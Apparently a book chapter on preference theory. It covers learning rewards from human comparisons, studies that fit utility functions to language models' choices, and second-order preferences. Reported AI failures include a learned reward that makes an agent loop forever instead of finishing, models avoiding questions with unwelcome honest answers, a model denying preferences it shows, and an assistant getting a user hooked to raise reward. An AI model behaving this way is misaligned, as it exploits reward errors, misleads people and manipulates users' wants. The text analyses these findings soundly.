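The experiment used one small game whose rewards the participants had just learned, so it is limited evidence about how people judge other things. It also couldn't show whether participants cared about good decisions or about where the van ended up. The two can be told apart only when luck affects the results, and this game involved no luck.

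### What comparisons of clips leave out

Knox and colleagues also prove that a machine with unlimited comparisons can always learn which policies are best if the comparisons are based on regret, but not always if they are based on summed reward.

In one example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some larger amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who compares total rewards without error prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. These answers give only an ordinal ranking of outcomes, but the agent needs cardinal utilities to choose between the actions. A rater who compares regret prefers the gamble if the win is more than 10, even when the gamble happens to lose, and prefers the safe action if the win is less than 10. Comparisons of total reward can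 also provide the missing information if the rater sometimes errs, because the rater will choose a larger win more reliably.

Even with errors, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal the overall level of the rewards, just as comparisons between Mara's two-night plans couldn't. That level can still determine which behaviour is best. A van that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its destination, while a van that gains 1 point per step may do better by never arriving.

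*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people compare regret but the developer assumes they compare summed reward. The reward model then learns the advantage of each step, which is how much worse the step is than the best one available. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

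If a machine learns these numbers exactly and treats them as rewards, it still finds the best policy. The numbers are the original rewards after reward shaping, in which the potential of each state is the highest total reward obtainable from that state. Learning can be faster, because the best step is the one with the highest immediate reward. This may explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people poorly.

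Learned rewards contain errors, however. If every reward is 1.5 too high, a step towards the destination earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The van then gains 1 point each time it drives away and back, and it can earn more by doing this forever than by arriving. Comparisons of clips of equal length would never reveal the error. If loops have negative totals instead, the van will try to finish even in a task where it should continue.

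Knox and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with choosing the step that had the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the totals around loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem. The average harm was small, but Knox and colleagues advise against relying on the usual assumption, because training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or continuing it.

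Most chatbot training avoids the issue by treating each reply as a complete one-step task. Knox and colleagues find this odd for a conversation with many turns, since it ignores everything that happens after the reply. They suggest interpreting the learned score as an advantage. The highest-scoring reply is then still the best, and later turns need no separate calculation because the rater has already taken them into account. This interpretation assumes raters can foresee where a conversation is going, which seems optimistic for long conversations.

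### Teaching people to fit the model

A developer could change the question so that people's answers fit the model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret (about 40 people per group) and trained others to calculate one of the two (ten people per group). Both methods moved people's answers significantly towards the intended model.

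Changing only the wording had a smaller effect. Asking nine participants which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their answers significantly towards summed reward, compared with asking which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Participants with no special instructions already leaned towards regret, so there was less room for a shift in that direction.

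In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants which path they would prefer "to start with". This was meant to make them consider where the van ended up, including any luck, but their answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

Participants trained to add up rewards gave answers that fit the summed-reward model much more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to worse driving than those learned from untrained participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that preferences based on summed reward aren't enough to fully determine the reward function, however closely people follow the rule.

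## Whether language models' own comparisons fit a utility function

Human raters tire quickly, so researchers rarely have enough comparisons from one person to test whether that person's whole preference relation fits a utility function. A language model can answer the same question twenty times and then compare thousands of other pairs. With that much data, researchers can count cycles, fit a number to each outcome, and check those numbers against comparisons they left out of the fitting.

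### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

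There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so they asked about only some 9,000, mostly pairs whose order was still in doubt. They then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumed that

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model. If the kayak's mean is 1 higher than a coffee mug's and both variances are 0.5, the kayak wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins 69% of the time. Whatever the variances, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so this model can't reproduce a cycle of majorities.

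Mazeika and colleagues measured how complete and transitive models' preferences were, and how well a utility function fit them. Their stand-in for completeness was average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in each pair. For transitivity, they estimated how often preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. For fit, they checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in new pairs. They compared each measure with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

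| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Frequency of cycles | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (for its logarithm) |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Random answers have an average confidence of 59% rather than 50% because 20 random answers seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues say that cycles fall below 1% in the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%.

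The fitted model greatly compresses GPT-4o's answers. With a thousand numbers, two for each outcome, it predicts most of the answers about pairs not used in the fitting. An exact utility function would predict all of them except those about tied outcomes.

The result also holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using separate lists of religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new comparisons on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and list.

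### Numbers from gambles

As in a reward model, the gaps between these fitted utilities measure how reliably one option beats another. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities also match how a language model values gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's comparisons. If $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1, the gamble should have a utility of 0, the average of the two.

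The average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. In the paper's chart, errors are near 1 for the weakest models and roughly 0.3 for the best, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. So the expected-utility property holds approximately in the most capable of these models. An average error of 0.3 is still large enough to allow reversals like Allais's between gambles of similar value.

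A model might pass this test by applying a textbook formula to the stated probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also used uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error was again smaller in more capable models, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.68.

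A large error would not have shown that a model violates the axioms. Its ranking of gambles might satisfy them with a different set of numbers, because the scale derived from the reliability of its choices need not match the scale derived from its attitudes to gambles.

### Always answering "A"

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that when GPT-4o is indifferent but has to pick a letter, it answers "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50% split, and doing so made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models.

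The improvement is only weak evidence of indifference, because averaging over both orders would also cancel a bias towards the first option. Such a bias would hide any preference too weak to overcome it. A model that can't compare the two outcomes might also pick the same letter in both orders.

The small-improvement argument suggests also testing the model with $3,100 instead of $3,000. An indifferent model should then take the money whichever option is listed first. A model that still answers "A" in both orders has either a gap in its preferences or a bias toward answering "A" that outweighs the extra $100. The increase to $10,000 can't distinguish these explanations, because it is large enough that the model would take the money under any of them.

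### Letting a model decline to choose

Forced choice makes completeness hard to test because the prompt doesn't offer the answer "I can't compare these". High confidence shows that a model is decisive, but completeness doesn't require decisiveness. Someone indifferent between most outcomes would have complete preferences and low confidence.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent. If averaging over both orders of the options already captured indifference, adding this answer should have changed little. Forced choice may create preferences that the model doesn't otherwise have. Alternatively, the model may have weak preferences but choose a neutral answer when it can, perhaps because developers trained it not to rank people's lives. The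 form of the question affects the preference relation, as it does in preference reversals in people.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Every model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48.2% of the time, and some always did.

Values are kinds of consideration, so "Depends" is a sensible reply here. As with Mara's dinners and concerts, it is only weak evidence of gaps in preferences between specific outcomes. But Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models detailed written dilemmas. Versions of Mistral's 8B model still gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, and Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly continued to choose one option over the other.

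Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the abstract values with the ranking implied by its decisions in the dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

- When the model had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2.
- When the model could be neutral about the abstract values only, the correlation rose for most models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
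- When the model could be neutral in both tasks, the correlation was near zero or negative for many models.

The rise in the second case suggests that forced answers mix firm preferences with arbitrary ones, and that the firm ones better predict choices in the dilemmas. The fall in the third case is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers and often had too few answers left to build a reliable ranking.

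### How a gap can fit a utility function

An incomplete preference relation can pass all three of Mazeika and colleagues' tests. Suppose an agent judges outcomes by two criteria and prefers one outcome to another only when both criteria favour it. When it is forced to choose and the criteria disagree, it follows the first. Its forced answers are then perfectly confident, contain no cycles and fit a utility function exactly, even though its preferences leave many pairs of outcomes unranked.

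Because each outcome has its own variance, the model may also fit an agent that splits its answers evenly when it can't compare two outcomes. Suppose Mara can't rank dinner against the concert with free drinks (C+) or without them (C). If C has a mean of 0 and C+ a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.05, and dinner has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 25, then C+ beats C 99.9% of the time, while dinner wins 46% of its comparisons with C+ and 54% with C. Dinner's large variance represents the incomparability, as a wide interval did earlier, and it fails in the same way if dinner can also improve.

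A good fit therefore shows that a model's answers to this kind of question are close to a complete and transitive relation, but not that the preferences behind them are complete. To test for completeness, researchers need to let the model say that it can't compare two outcomes, then slightly improve one of them and see whether it still says so.

### Wording and close comparisons

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the fitted utilities depend on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels and placed them inside long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

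Khan and colleagues found much less stability. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions, and varied only the order of the possible answers and whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

The two results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes ranging from an asteroid impact to a coffee mug, so the overall ranking can stay almost the same while many close comparisons change.

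Close comparisons matter for the best-known claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives saved. If a is the same for both countries and b is higher for Japan by d, one Japanese life is worth e^(d/a) American lives. With d = 0.46 and a = 0.2, that is ten lives. If a is 0.4, it is about three. So a model that pays little attention to the number of lives will have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

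### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues claim that large models have their own value systems, which guide what they do. They give two kinds of evidence beyond the fit. First, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity while it reads an outcome can predict that outcome's fitted utility. The formula did little better than chance with Llama 3.2 1B and nearly matched the ordinary fitted utilities in larger models. Second, when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

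The first finding shows that the network contains information about how it ranks outcomes, but so would a network that had only learned how people usually rank them. The second shows that the ranking carries over from one kind of question to another, though a model that names a painting is still only answering a question.

In another experiment, they mapped political views by having Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can therefore produce very different rankings depending on its instructions. A utility function fitted to its usual answers may describe the assistant character that developers trained it to play. That character could still matter in practice, since it is the one people use, but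 we shouldn't assume that the same utilities apply whenever the network runs.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

If the fitted utilities describe more than models' answers, they should help predict what models do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios, which they called revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these decisions were hypothetical, since a model that says it would divert a trolley, for example, hasn't actually done it.

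Wang and colleagues had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and start on the one they picked. The models usually avoided long, tedious tasks more than long, creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things equal, they would choose a question without this feature over one with it about 86% of the time.

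More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67 for cycles). This supports Mazeika and colleagues' main trend, using choices that have consequences. But strongly favouring whichever option is listed first, or second, can also produce cycles. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but we can learn little about how a model ranks tasks from a habit of picking the first option.

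These choices were still forced, so they can't show whether a model would rather do neither task. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a similar design but also lets the model opt out, and fixes the utility of opting out at zero. A positive utility then means the model would rather do the task than decline.

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for both its decision and the probability it assigns to each possibility. They then look for the loss function that best explains its decisions given those probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, this work found only moderate coherence.

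*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether preferences fitted to models' answers predict their actions in the last round of games, where no player has to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model ended up with. The errors for the partner's payoff and the environment varied in size with the game and the model.

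### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in half the prompts and from the bottom third in the other half. Other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

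| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could write better when asked to and that the judges could tell the difference. The last shows that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

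An agent that maximises expected utility needn't try harder for a better prize. If it loses nothing by trying, it should do its best for any prize that is better than nothing, even a low-ranked one. But the models did no better with a high-ranked outcome than with no outcome, and the plea for effort showed that they weren't already doing their best. This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as incentives on these tasks.

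*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a 2026 paper by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A fitted utility function may therefore be better at predicting what a model recommends, refuses or gives up on than how well it performs a task.

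## Preferences about one's own preferences

The options so far have been things like evenings, gambles and replies, but people also have preferences about what they prefer. Mara chooses concerts over dinner and dinner over studying, but she wishes she preferred studying. Philosophers call this wish a second-order preference or meta-preference. To represent it formally, we have to decide what kind of object a preference is when somebody ranks it against other preferences.

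### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt made the idea well known in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. One of his examples is a man who hates his drug addiction but always gives in to it. The man wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain.

In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it.

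Frankfurt wanted to explain what a person is and when a person's will is free. He called someone a "wanton" if he has no second-order volitions and so doesn't care which desires move him. The unwilling addict does care, but his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants.

Richard Jeffrey wanted to describe preferences about preferences with an ordinary preference relation. His example in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974) is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because one compares actions and the other compares preferences. Ji (2024), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, calls this example the first formal illustration of the idea.

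Amartya Sen criticized economists for using one ordering to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thought that someone with no use for distinctions between these things must be a bit of a fool.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen contrasted sympathy with commitment. A person acts from sympathy when she helps a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets her, and helping makes her feel better. If she helps because she thinks it is right, even though it leaves her worse off, she acts from commitment. To represent commitment, Sen replaced a single preference ranking with several that can themselves be ranked. A person could then have one ranking based on her own interests and another that counts other people's,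 and judge the second morally better.

### Ranking the 13 rankings

Following Sen, we can treat Mara's meta-preference as a relation over the 13 complete rankings of studying (S), dinner (D) and the concert (C). It contains the pair (S over D over C, C over D over S) because she would rather have the ranking that puts studying first.

That pair is only one of the 78 that the 13 rankings form, and there are about 527 billion complete ways to order the rankings. Even "I wish I preferred studying to concerts" has several meanings. Five of the 13 rankings put studying above the concert, five put the concert above studying, and three tie them. Mara may mean that each of the first five is better than each of the other five, which makes 25 comparisons. Or she may mean only that any ranking with the concert above studying would be better if the two swapped places, which makes five. The same lifting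 problem arose with dogs and cats, but here we lift from rankings instead of situations.

Ji suggests scoring each ranking by what it would lead Mara to choose, because by "preferring a preference" Ji means preferring to behave as if one held it. Suppose she thinks that, ideally, studying is worth 2, dinner 1 and the concert 0. To score a ranking, we look at what it would lead her to choose from each pair of options and add up the ideal values of her choices.

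| Ranking | Choice from S and D | Choice from S and C | Choice from D and C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S over D over C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| S over C over D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D over S over C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D over C over S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C over S over D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C over D over S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rankings closer to her ideal score higher. But the ranking that ties all three options also scores 5, because Ji assumes that an indifferent person ends up with the ideally better option. By this rule, Mara would be as well off if she didn't care how she spent her evenings as she would be if she wanted to study. That seems right if she only wants to get some studying done, but not if she wants to enjoy wanting to study.

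Ji also points out that if the menu never changes, and Mara cares only about what she picks from it, her meta-preference looks just like a first-order preference over S, D and C. Ji thinks this explains why some writers have doubted that second-order preferences add anything.

They become distinctive when menus vary. In Ji's model, the value of choosing option x from menu A is

v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v is the ideal value and r(A) is an option in the menu that serves as a reference point. The model deliberately ignores any interest in the evening itself. Suppose Mara's reference point is always the worst option. Turning down a concert to study is then worth 2 − 0 = 2, while studying because nothing else is available is worth 2 − 2 = 0. She would like to have a concert ticket so that she can take pride in refusing it. If her reference point is always the best option, choosing to study is worth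 0 and choosing the concert is worth −2. Having a ticket can then only make her feel guilty, and she would be safer without one.

### Scoring utility functions

We could instead write Mara's meta-preference as a function M that takes a utility function and returns a number. M has to give the same number to any two utility functions that express the same preference.

For example, suppose u gives the concert 2, dinner 1 and studying 0. The function 2u + 1 gives them 5, 3 and 1 and represents exactly the same preferences, including preferences over gambles. An obvious way to measure how much Mara favours studying is

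M(u) = u(S) − u(C),

but this gives −2 for u and −4 for 2u + 1, as if rewriting her preference had made it worse. Dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities solves the problem, since both functions then score −1. If all the utilities are equal, the gap is zero and M needs a separate value for that case.

If only the order of the utilities matters, M must keep the same value when the utilities undergo any increasing transformation, so it is a utility function over the 13 rankings. With cardinal utilities, M has infinitely many possible inputs, which we can picture as the points on a circle, plus a separate point in the middle for complete indifference. If we start with the concert first, dinner second and studying last, and make dinner more attractive relative to the other two, it draws level with the concert and then passes it. Continuing around the circle takes us through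 all six strict rankings and back to the start, with a single tie between each ranking and the next.

Utility functions can also express Mara's wishes about the strength of her preferences. With utilities of 1 for the concert, 0.1 for dinner and 0 for studying, she would give up a sure dinner for a small chance of a concert. She may wish that dinner were at 0.9, so that missing a concert bothered her less. That change would leave the order of the three options the same, so a ranking of their 13 possible rankings (counting ties) can't express this wish.

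But M can't represent a wish to care less about all three evenings, because dividing every utility by ten leaves the preference unchanged. To represent that wish, we would need to include something else she cares about, such as losing $20. If the utility gaps between the evenings shrink while the gap between keeping and losing $20 stays the same, her preferences have changed, and M can reflect the change.

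### Studying gladly or reluctantly

We can also make Mara's preferences part of the outcome. Each outcome then pairs an evening with the ranking she holds that evening, so there are 3 × 13 = 39 outcomes. Here are possible utilities for four of them.

| Evening | While ranking C over D over S | While ranking S over D over C |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2 | 0 |
| Studying | 1 | 3 |

Mara would most like to study gladly. Her second choice is to enjoy a concert, her third is to study reluctantly, and her last is to sit through a concert wishing she were at her desk. Given her present preference for concerts, going to one has a utility of 2 and studying has a utility of 1, so she goes to concerts. If she could change both her preference and what she does that evening, she would study gladly, for a utility of 3. One consistent utility function accounts for both her choices and her wish to study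 gladly.

We can't turn this into a ranking of the 13 rankings. If Mara is going to a concert, she would rather be someone who prefers concerts, and if she is going to study, she would rather be someone who prefers studying. Neither ranking is better, other things being equal. We could get a ranking of rankings from the larger set of outcomes only if she compared the rankings the same way whichever evening she had.

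| What Mara wants | Ranking of rankings | Function on cardinal utilities | Ranking of the 39 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prefer studying to concerts | yes | yes | yes |
| To mind less about missing a concert, without changing the order | no | yes | no |
| To want whichever evening she gets | no | no | yes |
| To leave two rankings uncompared | yes | no | yes |

The enlarged outcomes are the most flexible if we pair each evening with a cardinal utility function instead of a ranking, but they also require the most comparisons. Even when we use rankings, the 39 outcomes require 741 comparisons, against 78 for the rankings alone.

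All of these versions assume that the preferences Mara ranks are complete. If she can't compare dinner with the concert and wishes she could make up her mind, the preferences she ranks have to include incomplete ones. There would then be 29 preorders to rank, or 87 enlarged outcomes.

### Rankings that include themselves

Mara could also wish that she didn't mind preferring concerts, which is a preference about her meta-preference. No collection can contain both her three evenings and every ranking of its own members. The proof adapts Georg Cantor's argument that every set has more subsets than members.

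Suppose there were such a collection. Call an item self-topping if it is a ranking that places itself among its best items. The evenings aren't rankings, so they aren't self-topping. The ranking that ties everything is self-topping, because everything is among its best items. Let R be the ranking that ties all the items that aren't self-topping at the top and ties all the self-topping items below them. R ranks everything in the collection, so R must itself be in the collection.

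- If R is self-topping, it is in the lower group, so it doesn't place itself among its best items and is not self-topping.
- If R is not self-topping, it is in the top group, so it does place itself among its best items and is self-topping.

Both cases are contradictory, so the collection can't exist.

We can avoid the contradiction by using levels. Level 1 contains rankings of the evenings, level 2 contains rankings of level 1 rankings, and so on, so no ranking has to rank itself. The enlarged outcomes avoid it in a similar way. Each outcome includes a ranking of the three evenings, whereas Mara's meta-preference ranks the 39 outcomes and isn't part of any of them. Both formalisms always leave out some further preference.

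Larry Epstein and Tan Wang closed the hierarchy in a 1996 paper on games by allowing only preferences that meet certain regularity conditions. Each player has preferences between acts whose results depend on the facts and on the other players' preferences, which depend in turn on other players' preferences, and so on. Under the regularity conditions, a player's whole hierarchy amounts to a single preference over acts that depend on the facts and on the others' whole hierarchies. This doesn't conflict with Cantor's argument, which only rules out a collection that contains every ranking. However, the hierarchy describes players' uncertainty about what others prefer, rather than their preferences about their own preferences.

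Levels also raise the question of which one has authority. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and its higher level doesn't explain why it should count as what the person really wants. If Mara needed a third-order preference to back up the second, she would need a fourth to back up the third. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, which leaves no further question at higher levels. This describes how the regress stops in practice, but Watson could ask why that decision should have authority when the second-order desire didn't.

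Some wishes cause trouble because they refer to themselves. Stuart Armstrong, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, treats meta-preferences as changes to the weight of other preferences, and rules out the simplest loops by not letting any value endorse itself. Two values can still endorse or reject each other. A commenter proposed making values at each level apply only to those one level below, then looking at what happens as the number of levels grows, but noted that the result may never settle. Suppose Mara resolves to ignore all her wishes about her own preferences. The resolution is itself such a wish, so if it counts, she should ignore it, and if she ignores it, nothing stops it from counting. As levels are added, the resolution alternates between counting and not counting.

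In Armstrong's own, more ordinary example, many people dislike being told what they want and would reject whatever values an AI system worked out for them. He isn't sure how to deal with this, but suggests that if somebody would object equally to every answer, we may as well disregard the objection.

### Whether to change

Suppose Mara's utility function covers only evenings and assigns 2 to the concert, 1 to dinner and 0 to studying. She should refuse a pill that would make her rank studying first, dinner second and the concert last. After taking it, she would spend her free evenings studying, and each would be worth 0 instead of 2 by her present utilities.

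The same reasoning applies to any agent that judges every change by its present utility function u. On any menu, the option that maximizes u scores at least as high on u as the option that maximizes any other function. So if the agent will have the same options and information either way, replacing u can't improve its choices, as judged by u, and will usually make them worse.

This seems to make the unwilling addict irrational. If preferences matter only because of the choices they lead to, a rational person should always be content with the ones she has. A rule that Ji attributes to Sören Halldén has a similar consequence. In Halldén's thought experiment, brain surgery will leave a patient either unable to tell water from gasoline or unable to tell orange juice from grape juice. He likes both juices better than water, but he would rather keep his preference for water over gasoline. Halldén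 concluded that the value of preferring x to y is the difference in value between x and y. This rule is sensible for deciding which preferences to protect, but applied to Mara's utilities for evenings, it implies that preferring concerts to studying is worth 2 to her, so it can't represent her wish to lose that preference.

One exception arises when a person's preferences affect what other people choose, a situation MacIntosh (1992) discusses in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*. Suppose Mara's aunt can always tell what Mara prefers, and will pay for a long holiday full of concerts only if Mara sincerely prefers studying during term. Mara's love of concerts may then give her a reason to take the pill.

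Another exception is when the utility function itself gives value to the change. With the enlarged outcomes, Mara gets 2 if she stays as she is and goes to the concert, and 3 if she takes the pill and studies gladly, so she takes it. The pill changes the ranking inside the outcome but not her utility function over the 39 outcomes. An agent can therefore have a reason to change its preferences about how to spend an evening even while it protects its utility function from change.

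From Mara's ranking of the 13 rankings alone, we know that she would like the pill to work, but not how many concerts she would give up for it. We also need a rule for combining this ranking with her preferences about evenings. One simple rule is that the second-order preference always takes priority. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) rejects this rule and argues that second-order preferences are relevant to an action only if the action helps change or maintain first-order ones. On this view, Mara has a reason to join a study group that might make her like studying, but no additional reason to study tonight unless doing so would build the habit.

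The utilities in the table are consistent with this, since studying reluctantly is worth less to her than an enjoyable concert. But an addict might assign more utility to abstaining while he craves the drug than to taking it. He would then have a reason to abstain tonight even if doing so didn't reduce the craving. The enlarged outcomes can represent both kinds of person, so the choice of formalism doesn't settle whether the 2011 paper is right.

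### An assistant that can change what people want

People's preferences also change in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists habit, imitation and parental influence among the explanations, though some authors hold that the changes are superficial and that underlying preferences stay the same.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models AI systems that can cause such changes. In an ordinary decision problem, the reward function is fixed and only the state of the world changes. In this model, the person's reward function can also change, and the system's actions can affect how it changes. To evaluate a history, we then have to decide which of the person's reward functions to use.

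Suppose an assistant plans three evenings for Mara and can suggest concerts or a phone game. At first, a concert gives her a reward of 5 and the game gives her 1. If she plays the game once, she gets hooked, and from the next evening the game gives her 8 and a concert gives her 0.

| Reward function used | Three concerts | Three evenings of the game |
|---|---|---|
| The one she starts with | 15 | 3 |
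| The one she has each evening | 15 | 17 |
| The one she ends with | 15 | 24 |

The assistant will get Mara hooked if it maximises either the reward she experiences at the time or the reward according to the function she ends up with. Using her initial reward function prevents this. But suppose the new activity is learning the piano, which she finds dull on the first evening and loves from then on. The rewards can be exactly the same as before, so her initial reward function would rule out the piano too.

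Most people would want the assistant to treat the game and the piano differently. But the rewards only show how much Mara wants each activity before and after her preferences change, not whether she approves of the change. To distinguish the two cases, the assistant would also need her meta-preference or some other information about what makes an influence acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to act in the interests of someone whose reward function can change, and found that each either allows influence the person may not want or is too cautious. For example, a rule could require the system to do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person might have. If Mara would otherwise go to concerts on her own, this rule forbids piano lessons, because they would be a loss under her initial reward function. An acceptable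 definition may still exist, but adding up rewards doesn't seem to be enough.

### Refining one's values

People sometimes change their preferences by working out in more detail what they already care about, rather than by replacing them. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under quite general conditions it is worth pausing to do this before acting.

London and Mohseni's argument resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. They apply the idea to values by letting an agent divide a broad option into more specific ones. The broad option's value lies between the values of its specific versions. For example, if Mara thinks of studying only as "studying", and considers studying alone (worth 0) and studying with friends (worth 4) equally likely, she might value it at 2, the average. She would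 then choose dinner, which is worth 3. Once she distinguishes the two ways of studying, she can choose to study with friends and get 4. If the distinction hadn't changed her mind, she would still have had dinner, so she can't expect to lose by thinking about it, as long as the thinking itself has no drawbacks.

London and Mohseni extend this to conflicts. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and each wants it. At first, they see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. These seem equally good, and whatever one gains, the other loses. When they reflect on what they want it for, the arborist realises that he mainly values the seeds, and the baker that she mainly values the rind. They can now distinguish a good way of sharing, in which each gets the part they value, from a bad way, in which each gets the other part. They can agree on the good way,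 and both do better than they expected.

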